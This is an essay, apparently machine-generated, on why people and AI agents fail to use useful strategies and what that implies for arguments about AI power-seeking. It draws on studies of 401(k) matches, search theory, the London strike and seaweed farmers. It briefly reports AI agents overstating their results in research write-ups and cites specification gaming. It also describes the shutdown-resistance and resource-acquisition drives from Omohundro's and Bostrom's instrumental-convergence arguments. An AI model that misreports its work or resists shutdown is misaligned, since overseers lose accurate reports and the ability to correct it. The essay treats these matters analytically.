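# Why capable agents leave useful strategies unused, and what this means for predicting power-seeking in AI

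## What it means to leave a useful strategy unused

People often pursue a goal by a poor route when a much better one is available, and firms and trained AI systems do this too. They may never think of the better route, they may know about it and not act, or they may have a sound reason not to take it. Which of these reasons applies matters for a well-known argument that capable AI systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The argument assumes that agents use the means that would help them.

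In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, Anna Salamon asked why most people pursue their goals by routes far less effective than ones they could find if they tried. She was replying to a post about a would-be comedian who trains by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. She gave the more ordinary examples of people who type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor, and people who enter long training programs "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries.

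Salamon's answer starts with a randomly chosen eight-year-old who sits a calculus test. The child fails because most possible answers are wrong and nothing steers him to the right ones, so there is no need to explain the failure by a fear of success. Salamon thinks adults pursue their goals in much the same position: most courses of action achieve very little, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough toward the few that work well. She writes that people "mostly just do things" and do not automatically take steps that would help, such as asking themselves what they are trying to achieve and how they could tell if they had achieved it, finding out how others reached the same goal, and testing unfamiliar methods while keeping track of the results.

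Salamon calls this a guess, and the essay contains no data. In a May 2026 follow-up, the blogger chrislakin offers a kinder reading. Asking why someone who says they want to "learn Chinese" downloads Duolingo, a language-learning app, chrislakin guesses that such people are really optimizing for other things. If the user mainly wants a pleasant ten minutes on the train, choosing the app is not a mistake. Deciding which reading fits a particular case requires tighter definitions than either writer gives.

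### Goals, means and power

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. An instrumental strategy is a course of action that an agent values because it helps reach another goal. Trained AI systems act through a policy, a rule (often a neural network) that maps situations to actions. A policy can produce competent behavior without containing any explicit goal or plan, which is one reason to be careful when predicting what a system will do from what would serve its goal.

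Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, options, influence or freedom from shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically in 2021. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) summarizes their definition of a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions, the rules that score outcomes. An agent in a high-power state is therefore well placed to pursue a wide range of goals.

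In AI, the idea that some means are useful for nearly every end goes back to Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defines "drives" in advanced systems as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. The robot will resist being switched off because it can't play chess without power, and it will try to acquire resources because they help with chess, as they do with nearly everything.

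In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some instrumental goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this general claim instrumental convergence. He disliked the word "drive", noting that a typical person has no drive to fill out a tax return, even though filing one averts trouble that would interfere with most other things the person wants.

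The "and so" in Bostrom's claim infers that agents will pursue a means from the fact that it is useful to them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates usefulness from pursuit, remarking that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

### When an unused strategy is a lapse

A strategy is unexploited when the agent could carry it out, it would on balance advance the agent's goals, and the agent does not use it. Any of these conditions can fail without an onlooker noticing. One of Salamon's two-finger typists, for example, may have an old hand injury that rules out touch-typing. Or she may be able to learn it but be retiring next month, too soon to make up the time lost to weeks of slow practice. Or she may already practice every evening and keep to two fingers at the office, where the onlooker sees her, until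 touch-typing becomes faster.

Both a strategy's drawbacks and an agent's goals should be understood broadly here. Bostrom points out that the handloom weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have had good instrumental reasons, since the efficient new machine would make their skills obsolete. Thorstad is showing restraint rather than overlooking an opportunity when he leaves the bank alone, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others, and robbing it would not advance his goals taken together.

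A genuine lapse is therefore hard to prove, because almost any behavior looks sensible under some combination of preferences and costs. In *$100 Bills on the Sidewalk*, Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2011) found a case that is very hard to explain this way. It involves the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account in which many employers match what a worker pays in, up to a threshold. The economists studied workers over 59½ at seven companies who could withdraw their savings at any time without penalty. Such a worker can pay in enough to earn the full match, withdraw her own contribution soon after, and keep the employer's money. The 2005 working paper version gives the example of a 60-year-old who earns $52,000 and whose employer matches her contributions dollar for dollar up to 6% of salary. If she currently pays in nothing, she can gain $3,120 a year. At the average firm, 36% of eligible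 older workers passed up at least some of the match, losing an average of 1.6% of annual pay, or $507.

The usual explanations do not fit the evidence well. The great majority of these workers were fully vested, so they would keep the match if they left the company. In a survey at one of the firms, workers outside the plan estimated on average that joining would take 1.7 hours. Of the respondents who contributed too little for the full match, 86% said they were not saving enough, so they still had a use for the money. They did know less about the plan (21% could state the match rate, compared with 41% of those who contributed enough) and showed some signs of procrastination. The effort of working out what to do probably does not make the behavior rational, since hundreds of dollars were at stake every year, but the survey did not measure that effort.

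Choi and colleagues suggest that lapses like this can persist because nobody else can profit from them. Omohundro similarly argues that economic and evolutionary pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. Such pressure could be the "force" that Salamon says is missing. A worker who ignores her employer's match loses money every year, but no rival drives her out of business. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI, however, to look for its own weaknesses before anyone exploits them, provided the search doesn't take too many resources.

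### What has to happen before an agent uses a strategy

Even a clear lapse does not reveal its own cause. To sort the evidence, it helps to write down what normally has to happen before a strategy comes into use:

1. The strategy comes to mind, or the agent tries it, perhaps by accident.
2. The agent comes to value it correctly.
3. The agent's other aims allow it.
4. The agent acts on that judgment.

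An agent can act out of habit, responding to a familiar situation in a familiar way without comparing options. It can also satisfice, which means it stops searching at the first option that is good enough, and so may never think of a better one.

This list is a way to sort cases, not a theory from the literature, and real decisions need not follow its order. A decent person, for example, may never estimate what a robbery would bring in. A strategy that an agent's other aims rule out does not count as unexploited in the sense defined above. The list still includes this kind of restraint because it can look exactly like a lapse to an outside observer.

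Bostrom's case for convergence relies on the claim that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons, and so to act in ways that achieve their goals. But people, at least, can recognize a useful strategy and still not use it. Foerst, Klug and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge vs. Action*, questioned 408 students at the University of Vienna about study strategies. Depending on the type of strategy, the students correctly identified 88% to 96% of the useful ones, but said they did not use 23% to 35% of those they had identified.

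The students' reasons suggest that this was not always a failure to act on good judgment. The most common reason was lack of time. Others were that they could not use the strategy effectively, that it had no benefit in the situation, or that it was too arduous. A student who cannot use a method well is not leaving a useful strategy unused. Foerst and colleagues also raise the possibility that deeper study is not worth the time for a student facing a multiple-choice exam. Since these are self-reports, "no time" could also be an excuse.

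AI agents built on language models raise the same difficulty. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted solutions where agents would come across them. In the AppWorld test environment, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but exploited it in fewer than 7%. This rules out a simple failure to find the information. However, an agent can have text in its input without considering it as an option, and it might also have passed over the command because using it looked like cheating. Engländer attributes the result to a lack of "environmental curiosity", the capability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. The available tools, the computation allowed at test time and the training data all affected this capability, which fits an attention problem somewhat better than a reluctance to cheat.

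*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) gives a closer example of the failure to act. The agent's task was to trap a cat by placing walls. Before play began, its notes already contained the right advice: build continuous walls, close the gaps between them, and seal the gateways that several escape routes share. But the agent did not turn that advice into moves before the cat neared the boundary. In another game, the agent used the word "mobility" correctly but did not consistently count the future legal moves it refers to. This is arguably a missing skill, because an agent that cannot turn a principle into moves cannot yet use the strategy.

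### How researchers detect the gap

These causes can produce identical behavior, so researchers intervene to try to tell them apart. They block the agent's usual option, supply information it may lack, or tell it to use the strategy. They then check whether its behavior changes and whether the change lasts after the intervention ends.

Blocking people's usual option forces them to try alternatives, as a strike on the London Underground did for commuters. If people return to the old option as soon as it reopens, it probably suited them, or the habit was strong. If some stay with the replacement, they had likely overlooked a better option. With AI agents, blocking also helps to separate capability (what a system can do) from propensity (how often it chooses to do it). In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents tasks with an official route and a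 shortcut. They varied one factor at a time, blocking the official route in one version, permitting the shortcut in another, and permitting it but making it useless in a further one. An agent that takes the shortcut only when the official route is blocked could presumably have taken it all along.

To test whether information would raise contributions, Choi and colleagues mailed surveys to the older workers at one company who were missing part of the match. A randomly chosen half received extra questions that explained the match and the free withdrawals, and asked them to work out what they would lose by not contributing. The median answer was $1,200 a year. Over the next three months, contribution rates rose by 0.16% of pay in this group and by 0.08% in the control group, a statistically insignificant difference. This does not rule out ignorance as the problem, because fewer than one in five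 of the workers below the threshold returned a survey, and many of the rest may never have read it. For those who completed it, the published estimate is an increase of 0.67% of income, also statistically insignificant. The mailing did not close the gap, but it is still unclear whether a thorough explanation would have.

An agent can also be told about a strategy and still be unable to use it. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports a test of this with awkward languages such as Brainfuck. The strongest agents wrote programs in an ordinary language that generated the awkward code for them. Written advice to do the same did not help three weaker agents, but a small library of helper code did, although it contained no solved problems. The weaker agents already had the idea from the advice but could not build the code they needed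 to carry it out. If the researchers had tested only written advice, these agents would have seemed to be ignoring a good suggestion.

Researchers studying children's memory in the 1960s and 1970s routinely taught children strategies explicitly. For example, young children often do not rehearse a list they have to learn, so experimenters told them to. Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, distinguish two possible outcomes. A child with a production deficiency does not use the strategy unprompted, but can use it after training and then remembers more. If a child uses the strategy but remembers no more, the child has a mediational deficiency. Researchers nearly always found production deficiencies, and only these resemble a useful strategy left unused.

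Brown and Campione (1977), in *Memory Strategies in Learning*, judge training by whether performance improves, whether the improvement lasts, and whether the child carries the strategy over to similar tasks. Brief instruction improved performance, but less experienced children tended to drop the strategy when nobody told them to continue. Longer training could make the improvement last for months or even years, but children still rarely used the strategy flexibly in new situations.

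Young children may give up a strategy that works partly because they do not see the need for it. In the early school years they typically predict that they will remember every item on a list that is too long for them, and a child who expects to remember everything has little reason to rehearse. That child would be undervaluing the strategy. But rehearsing takes effort, and a child who is told to rehearse may do it to please the adult. So although the experiments establish that the child can rehearse and that rehearsing raises the score, they do not establish that the higher score was worth the effort to the child.

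Brown and DeLoache also objected that the standard experiment sorts children into those who use the strategy and those who do not, but does not show what the non-users are doing. The non-users may be entirely passive, or they may be using a method that the experimenter did not think to look for.

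## Options that never come to mind

Rehearsing a list seems obvious once someone has suggested it, but a child has to think of it first. Adults face the same problem on a larger scale. Nobody can consider more than a tiny fraction of what they could do next, so some useful strategies go unused because they never come to mind. It is hard to tell when an agent missed a strategy because it sensibly limited its search and when it overlooked something it should have seen.

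### Why search has to be selective

An agent with b options at every step that plans d steps ahead has b^d possible plans. With ten options per step, there are 1,000 plans of three steps and 10 billion plans of ten steps. This agent would have to think ten times faster to look one step further in the same time.

Chess has too many possible lines of play for a player to examine them all. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a game allow about 10^24 legal variations, which works out to roughly 32 legal moves per turn. A computer that examined a billion variations a second would need about 32 million years to get through them.

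Simon then tried a shortcut on two middle-game positions. The player looks for future positions that are clearly won, picks a move that might lead to one, and works through the opponent's replies. If a reply spoils the plan, the player tries another move. Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. But the player may miss a winning move if it leads to positions they do not recognize as won.

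Simon distinguished all the options objectively open to an agent from the smaller set that it "considers" or "perceives". An agent can choose only from the smaller set, even if there are better options outside it. He also proposed a simpler way to judge outcomes, as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A man selling his house, for example, might accept any offer of $15,000 or more. Psychologists call this cutoff an aspiration level. Simon soon named this kind of search satisficing.

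One objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, even though both are above the line. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Extra money may also matter so little beyond a certain point that it is close enough to rate offers only as acceptable or unacceptable. Under either answer, the seller still needs a way to decide where to draw the line.

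### When stopping early is right

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out when to stop in one kind of search. His searcher, Pandora, faces a row of closed boxes, each holding a reward. She knows how likely the different reward sizes are, but she must pay a fee to open a box and see what it holds. She can stop whenever she likes and keep the best reward she has found.

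Leaving aside any delay before she sees the contents, Pandora gives each box a value z that solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the reward in the box, c is the fee, and E means the average over everything the box might contain. The left side is the average improvement from opening the box when she already holds a reward of z. A disappointing box counts as zero improvement, not as a loss, because she can keep what she has. Pandora opens the box with the highest z first. She stops once her best reward so far exceeds the z of every box that is still closed.

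If the rewards in boxes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that already holds z gains (1 − z)²/2 on average by opening another box. With a fee of 0.02, this gain equals the fee when (1 − z)² = 0.04, so z = 0.8. At that point the next box has a one in five chance of being better and would add 0.1 on average if it were, so the expected gain is 0.02 and the agent may as well stop. It should go on at 0.7, where the expected gain is 0.045, but not at 0.9, where it is only 0.005.

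Better options exist when this agent stops. If it opened 100 boxes, it would typically find a reward of about 0.99, but it would pay 2.00 in fees. With plenty of boxes available, an agent that stops at the first reward of at least 0.8 opens five on average, finding a reward of about 0.90 and paying 0.10 in fees. So the better rewards it leaves behind do not count as unexploited strategies.

The threshold z depends on the fee for opening a box. If the fee falls to a hundredth of its original value, z rises from 0.8 to 0.98. So an agent that can search with very little effort has much less reason to settle.

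The order of search also matters, and the best order can be counterintuitive. Weitzman imagines a research department with two possible technologies, of which it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has an 80% chance of saving nothing and a 20% chance of saving 240. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the department does slightly better by trying omega first (56.3) than by trying alpha first (55.9), because it can stop if omega succeeds and still develop alpha if omega fails. If it always started with alpha, the safer project, it would sometimes save 100, stop there, and never learn whether omega would have saved 240.

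Pandora has a large advantage over real people, though, because she can see all the boxes. Weitzman lists the random arrival of new opportunities among the things his model leaves out. Somebody who has never thought of a strategy has no box for it and no estimate of what it might yield. So even when the rule justifies ending a search, the options that person never thought of may still have been worth considering.

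### How search costs can excuse too much

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply this reasoning to thinking in general. They call a mind resource-rational if it uses whichever of its available mental procedures has the best expected result after accounting for the time and effort involved. For example, someone who guesses a quantity by starting from a familiar number and adjusting it may stop before reaching the right answer. This can still be the best procedure if further adjustment would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth.

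Almost any lapse can be made to look rational if a theorist is free to choose how much effort to attribute to the agent. If the agent with the evenly spread boxes stops at 0.3 when the fee is 0.02, it looks foolish. But if opening a box takes unobserved effort equivalent to a fee of 0.245, 0.3 is exactly the right place to stop. Inferring that effort from the agent's behavior and then using it to explain the same behavior is circular.

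Lieder and Griffiths reply that a resource-rational model has to make predictions that can fail. The theorist specifies the available procedures and the time and effort each requires, derives the best procedure, compares its predictions with data and then revises the assumptions. In the guessing case, people should adjust further when mistakes matter more and less when time is shorter. This is a reasonable defense of the method, but only where someone can estimate the time and effort without inferring them from the lapse itself. The older workers who passed up their employer's match come close to meeting this condition, because a survey asked some of them how long joining the plan would take.

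In laboratory experiments, researchers can make the better option very easy to carry out, pay people to find it, or ask them to keep looking. If people still miss it, the time and effort of searching become a much weaker explanation.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Abraham Luchins gave people three jars and asked them to measure out a certain amount of water. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. Participants solved five problems in a row that could all be solved this way.

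The next task was to measure 20 units with jars that held 23, 49 and 3. The long recipe from the practice problems still works, but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. On the first two problems of this kind, 83% of the practiced group used the long recipe, compared with fewer than 1% of a control group that skipped the practice. So far this could be ordinary satisficing, since the participants had a method that worked and little reason to look for another.

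The next problem is harder to explain that way. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the recipe gives 42, which is wrong. The answer is 28 − 3, yet 64% of the practiced group failed to find it, compared with 5% of the control group. The practiced group had no good enough answer to settle for, and the control group's results show that the arithmetic was easy, so practice had made an easy option harder to see. Luchins's word "mechanization" suggests a habit, and the experiment does not cleanly separate habit from failing to think of the option, because someone who automatically uses the old recipe also has less chance to think of a new one.

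In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar three-move one, and asked for the shortest win. Players who had spotted the famous mate said that they were looking for something better, but eye-tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the famous mate no longer worked, experts could find the shorter one.

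That comparison rules out a lack of skill as the explanation. Satisficing also fits poorly, since the players knew the researchers did not want a slower win and believed they were still searching. They were looking in the wrong place. In a companion study from the same year, the familiar solution reduced experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. The very best players were less susceptible, so skill gives some protection.

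Gabrielle Adams and colleagues (2021), in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, found that people tend to miss options that involve removing something. In one experiment, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof could hold a brick above a toy figure. A single block at one corner propped up the roof. Participants earned $1 if they succeeded and paid 10 cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the block, which cost nothing and let the roof rest on the solid layer below. Only 41% of participants did this. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 61% did.

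The reminder did not change the payoffs, and removing a block is less work than adding several. But it may have done more than bring an idea to mind, because some participants could have assumed that they were not allowed to take the structure apart, and the reminder would have corrected them. Other experiments by the same group are evidence against this being the full explanation. People who had to make a grid pattern symmetrical in as few clicks as possible found the subtractive solution more often after extra practice, and less often when a second task distracted them. Practice and distraction don't change the rules, but both plausibly change how widely a person searches.

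Looking for additions first may be a sensible default if additions usually work. A resource-rational account could accommodate that, but it would still have to explain why people gave up money in a task where a short reminder was enough to change what many of them did. Even so, 39% of the participants who read the reminder did not remove the block, so making people aware of an option does not guarantee that they will use it.

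### What AI systems overlook

Language models show something similar to the missing subtractions. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning kept producing similar ideas. Reasoning models produced more varied ones, but no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that some effect does not exist. Human scientists propose null hypotheses more freely. The models could presumably write one if asked, so the gap seems to lie in what they propose unprompted. It is less clear whether the idea never arises or whether training has made models favor positive claims.

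*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much more demanding test by the research group Epoch AI. Agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

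Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently because Sol copied methods it already had access to. Sol's technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% once Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times. Both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

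The agents had trouble getting the method to work as well as thinking of it. Owen and Bye also tested agents that had the idea, and those fell short too. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several experiments went badly, which may be a case of trying a known option too little. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when the researchers gave it the paper.

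These results may date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

Mathematics looks different. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The AI systems did more than find counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

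Some of these solutions used ideas that mathematicians already had but had not applied to the problem. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favorite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from another field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". Sometimes the answer itself had already been published. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Google's Gemini found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper that had solved one of Paul Erdős's problems without anyone noticing. In cases like these, people had overlooked the option, and a system that had read far more widely found it.

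### Does cheap checking explain the difference?

A mathematician or a machine can check a proposed proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. Lean, a computer language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows. A system can therefore try strange ideas and quickly discard the failures. Testing a new training technique, by contrast, takes many hours of GPU time, and random variation can hide whether it worked. In Weitzman's terms, Pandora pays a higher fee to open the box and sees less clearly what is inside.

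Judging research ideas without testing them does not reliably solve this problem. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) found that small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts, and Evans found only weak agreement between automated judges and experts. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also notes that agents have made their progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

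Easy checking isn't enough by itself, however. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, a budget of $300 per problem, and Lean to check the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems. A formal check isn't strictly necessary either. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, and only 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

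Machine learning tasks where changes are quick to test offer a better comparison. One is a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted the existing solution, for example by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. All three could test their changes quickly, so ease of testing doesn't explain the difference, which most likely comes from the models themselves.

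Quick feedback probably explains part of the contrast between mathematics and Epoch's test, but an agent can use it to refine a familiar approach without thinking of a different one. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, another LessWrong post, describes an AI system whose low-level GPU code ran more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better". The post also lists deeper contributions by people, such as Muon, a new training algorithm that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%.

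The difference in results may also come from the number of problems in each test. Epoch's agents had to match one particular human result, whereas OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. The 372 results include full solutions to 63% of the problems they address, or about 6% of those posed. If agents were equally good at inventing training techniques, they would still usually fail a test with only one technique. Owen and Bye plan to repeat their test with more techniques.

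## Why experience does not always reveal the better method

An agent that has thought of a better method can still fail to find out that it is better. It may never try the method, or may give up after one bad result. It may also use the method for years without noticing which feature makes the difference. An agent needs new experience if it has never tried the method, but if it has missed the important feature, it needs help interpreting the experience it already has.

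### How one bad result can end the search

Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn their value. While an agent tests something new, it forgoes the option that currently looks best. Economists often study this trade-off as a "two-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. In 1974 Michael Rothschild applied it to a shop that does not know how customers will respond to its prices. Even a shop that experiments optimally can settle on the wrong price permanently, because at some point another test no longer seems worth its cost.

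Suppose option A always pays 0.6, while option B pays 1 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. B is better because it pays 0.8 on average. An agent that doesn't know this tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. There is a 20% chance that B pays nothing the first time, which leaves its average at 0, and the agent never chooses it again. If B pays the first time, the agent tries it again, and there is a 20% chance that it pays nothing the second time. B's average then falls to 0.5, which is below 0.6, so the agent drops it. The chance that the agent has dropped B for good after at most two trials is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. If B pays both times, one loss is no longer enough to make the agent drop it, but further losses can be, and this raises the total chance to about 43%.

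The agent corrects overestimates of B but not underestimates. If B's early results are unusually good, the agent keeps choosing it and soon learns its true average. If they are unusually bad, the agent stops choosing B and so stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate.

Trying B ten times before deciding would cut the chance of wrongly dropping it to about 3%. But the agent doesn't know in advance that B is good. If B yielded a reward only 40% of the time, the agent would earn 2 fewer units on average over those ten trials than if it had stayed on A. Risking that loss is reasonable if the agent has hundreds of choices left, but not if it has only a dozen. Giving up on B early is therefore a mistake only if the agent will face the choice often enough to make more testing worthwhile.

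### The London Underground strike

Commuters face the same choice every working day, often for years, so they have plenty of reason to test their options. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a strike on February 5 and 6, 2014 that closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. Most passengers paid with an Oyster card, whose number let the economists follow each traveler from day to day. They limited their sample to the 18,113 cardholders who used the Underground every non-strike weekday morning over four weeks, had one usual pair of stations, and traveled on at least one strike day.

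The card data show where people entered and left the network, but not whether the strike forced them to find a new route. The economists therefore tried three definitions of an affected commuter:

- someone who made a different journey from usual during the strike
- someone whose usual entry or exit station closed
- someone whose trip took much more or less time than usual, with cutoffs ranging from 20% to a factor of two.

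The researchers compared the groups by difference-in-differences. They measured how much the affected group's behavior changed from before the strike to after it, then subtracted the change among the other commuters over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that altered everyone's travel equally.

The easiest results to interpret come from 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same journey on every working day before the strike. On February 14, the last working day in the data, the share making a different journey was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among affected commuters than among the rest, depending on the definition. The data end about a week after the strike, so we can't tell from them whether people kept their new routes for months.

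Larcom and colleagues think the true figure is close to 5.4 points, the estimate from the first definition. The other definitions leave some affected people in the comparison group, such as those who usually change trains at a station that closed. But the first definition selects people by their own behavior. Someone who likes variety, or whose workplace is about to move, is more likely to travel differently both during the strike and after it. The definition based on station closures, which do not depend on a traveler's inclinations, gives 2.6 points.

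Affected commuters also cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others, or roughly 20 seconds on a typical 32-minute trip. This average includes the large majority who kept their old route, so those who switched probably saved much more.

Commuters seem to have missed better routes before the strike partly because the Underground map shows how lines connect but distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 meters apart, yet many passengers still paid £4.70 for the 20-second ride. The economists measured the map's distortion around each station. Affected commuters in more distorted areas were generally less likely to return to their old journey after the strike, though not in every version of the analysis. There was some sign that people who had been using slow lines were also less likely to return. This suggests that commuters had mistaken beliefs about the alternatives.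 A habit formed during the two-day strike would be a strange explanation for why they kept their new routes, since habit should not depend on the map's accuracy and many commuters kept comparing routes after the strike before settling on one.

Larcom and colleagues consider it implausible that the effort of searching justified commuters in keeping to their usual route. They apply Weitzman's stopping rule, under which a commuter should try another route unless the burden of the trial outweighs the expected gain. Using research on how much commuting lowers people's satisfaction with life, they value a saving of 40 seconds a day for four years at about £380. A commuter who had stopped searching for good reason would have to find one day's trial so unpleasant that it would take more than £380 to make up for it.

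The figure is probably too high. Forty seconds every working day for four years adds up to between eleven and twelve hours, so £380 works out at more than £30 an hour. At the average take-home pay the economists use for London, the same time would be worth about £150. One trial may also be too few, since journey times vary, and a commuter who experiments risks arriving late for work. Still, £150 is a lot compared with the trouble of one unfamiliar journey, and the estimate leaves out other advantages a new route may have, such as emptier trains. In the abstract of the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) conclude a little more cautiously that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behavior.

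Most commuters went back to their old route. Even on the economists' preferred estimate, only about one affected commuter in twenty found a better one. The old route may well have suited the rest, but they had tried the alternatives on two chaotic days with fewer trains running. Some may have rejected a good route after an unusually bad first trial, much as the agent rejects B.

It is unclear from the strike why those who switched had not done so earlier. They may have underrated the other route or never thought of it. Routine could also have kept them from asking whether there was a better route.

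### Seaweed farmers who missed what mattered

Trying an option is not enough if the agent doesn't keep track of what it tried. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water, and harvest them five or six weeks later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average, with many harvests a year.

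The economists asked 489 farmers about their methods. Nearly all could say how far apart they placed their lines, but 86% could not state the size of their pods, and 87% would not guess the best size. Pod sizes varied widely even within a single farmer's plot, so the farmers were in effect running an experiment on pod size every season without recording it.

The economists then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one version, farmers cut pods as they normally would, and the economists sorted the pods into small, medium and large before planting. The median farmer stood to gain an estimated 7% in income by moving from his average size to the best of the three, and 23% by moving from the worst to the best. The other version tested a wider range of sizes, and the median estimated gain was 38%.

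These are projections from the trials, and no one measured the farmers' later incomes. They assume that seaweed prices would not fall if every farmer produced more. The best size in a single trial also tends to look better than it is, because part of its lead may be luck. With about 300 pods per farmer, luck is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

Farmers did pay attention to the distance between pods, and they typically used about 15 cm. In the trials, 15 cm beat 20 cm for 80% of farmers. The same farmers, with the same experience, had got the spacing roughly right but the pod size wrong. General carelessness or a lack of interest in higher yields would not explain that difference.

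Hanna and colleagues explain why experience can fail to reveal the better method with a model in which attention takes effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 1% chance that pod size matters, and that getting it right would be worth $100 a season if it does. The expected benefit is $1, so if keeping track of pod sizes takes effort worth $5, it makes sense to ignore them. But if size does matter, he loses $100 every season and never finds out, because he doesn't note which pods were large. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the same thing happened to surgeons before the germ theory of disease, and to Indian textile firms that tolerated cluttered factory floors.

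The farmers watched or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting in the trials, and they had access to all the results. Yet when the researchers returned, farmers who had taken part had not changed their pod sizes significantly compared with a control group, which suggests that a lack of data was not the only problem. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table showing which size had earned the most on his own plot, and talked it through with him. About two months later, these farmers' pods were around 7 grams larger relative to the control group's, on an original average of 106 grams.

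The evidence for this last step is weaker than it first appears. The 7-gram effect is marginally significant, and pods in both groups were smaller than at the start of the study, so the summary seems to have limited a decline in pod size. The evidence that farmers responded differently to the trial and to the summary is statistically stronger. However, farmers whose trials favored larger pods appear to have begun increasing pod size before they saw the table, so some may have learned from the raw results.

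The table simultaneously drew attention to pod size, spared farmers the arithmetic, and came with a recommendation from visiting researchers. Deference to the visitors is probably not the main explanation, since only about 10% of farmers had said they would change their methods on the advice of the government or an aid organization. A lack of experimentation may also have played a part, since the larger gains in the trial with the wider range suggest that the best size was sometimes one the farmer had never used.

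### Behavior that training never samples

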